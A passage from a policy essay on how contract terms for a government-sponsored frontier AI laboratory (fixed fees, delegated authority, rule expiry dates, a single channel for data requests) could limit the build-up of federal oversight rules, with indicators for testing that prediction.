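Safety is another argument for some independence. An FFRDC is supposed to give its sponsor objective advice, which is why the National Academies want the weapons laboratories to help define the "what". Researchers who think a model is unsafe need to be able to say so to officials who badly want to use it. A contractor that depended on those officials for its fee, its contract and every routine approval would find that harder. This matters more if *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is right that someone could misuse a national project to undermine democracy.

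Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. That is a fair warning about the technology, but the prediction here depends more on how federal sponsors behave when they pay a contractor to do risky work. The evidence for that behavior also comes mostly from nuclear sites.

### What could a contract change?

A *fixed fee* would remove one reason to chase ratings, but it would probably matter least. The evidence from DOE and NASA is weak, and a company with billions of dollars in other revenue might not care much about a fee of a few percent. In AI, a fixed fee would have the advantage of not rewarding the contractor for racing to improve whatever abilities the sponsor could test. The contract would still need a separate penalty for serious security failures.

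The 2015 commission's central bargain, delegated authority in exchange for transparency, could do more to protect an AI laboratory's freedom. Such a laboratory could easily be unusually open, because its computers can record who used a model and what each experiment did. The contract might let it start any training run below a certain size after filing a plan, while larger runs would need a federal decision. Cleared officials could inspect the records at any time without having to approve each step.

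The weak point is the response to bad news. If the laboratory loses authority for reporting a problem, its managers will report fewer problems. The contract would have to specify in advance which failures would suspend which authorities, and for how long. It could also let a routine request go ahead if the sponsor had not answered within, say, ten days, but a request to give outsiders access to the weights should not count as routine.

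*One channel for data calls* would be cheap and fairly easy to set up. The White House, Congress, the military and several intelligence agencies would want to know what the laboratory was doing, and some would want to use its models. One federal office could combine their requests and reject duplicates. This would also help security at an AI laboratory, because each additional group with access to a model creates another opportunity for someone to steal it. But the office could not refuse a request that the law required the laboratory to answer, and it might become another office whose approval the laboratory needed.

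*Expiry dates* deal most directly with the accumulation of rules. In the earlier calculation, ten new rules a year that each lapsed after five years would level off at 50. If the sponsor renewed half of the rules due to expire each time, the total would level off at 100. If it renewed all of them, the total would keep growing and the expiry dates would only add paperwork.

It is therefore crucial whether a rule lapses or stays in force when no one reviews it. DOE's orders stayed in force even when the department missed its deadlines for recertifying them. A real expiry date would end a rule unless an official gave a reason for keeping it. Expiry dates would be reckless for the basic protections around model weights, which could lapse because someone forgot a date. Those protections should have a required review but stay in force until the sponsor decides otherwise. Rules on travel, purchasing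 and reporting could safely lapse.

Expiry dates and delegated authority would probably help most, since they limit how long controls last and which decisions they cover. No contract could fully protect the laboratory, because the sponsor would still control clearances and funding. A contractor's best protection might be to negotiate these terms before the work began, while it could still refuse.

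### Signs to watch

Outsiders would not see most of what happened inside such a laboratory. But GAO or a congressional committee with clearances could publish counts and waiting times without revealing any research. These signs would help to test the prediction over the first five to ten years:

| Sign | Supports the prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract requirements | The total rises every year and few lapse | The total levels off early |
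| Response to a failure | New rules reach unrelated work and outlast the repair | New rules cover the cause and then expire |
| Ordinary business | Officials begin approving salaries and purchases | The contractor still decides, subject to audits |
| Waiting times | Approvals for software, staff and experiments slow down | They stay short as the laboratory grows |
| Federal overseers | Their number grows faster than the laboratory's staff | They stay few, with more AI experts among them |
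| Resignations | Researchers leave and blame approvals | Researchers stay although rivals are hiring |

The number of overseers should be compared with the laboratory's staff, not its budget. An AI laboratory would spend so much on computers that even a very large federal office would look small relative to its budget.

The best time to judge whether oversight was accumulating would be a year or two after the first serious failure, when the immediate repairs were finished. If controls on unrelated work were still in place, the laboratory would be following DOE's path. If the laboratory had strict security from its first day and the same rules ten years later, its researchers might have very little freedom, but the prediction that oversight accumulates would have been wrong.
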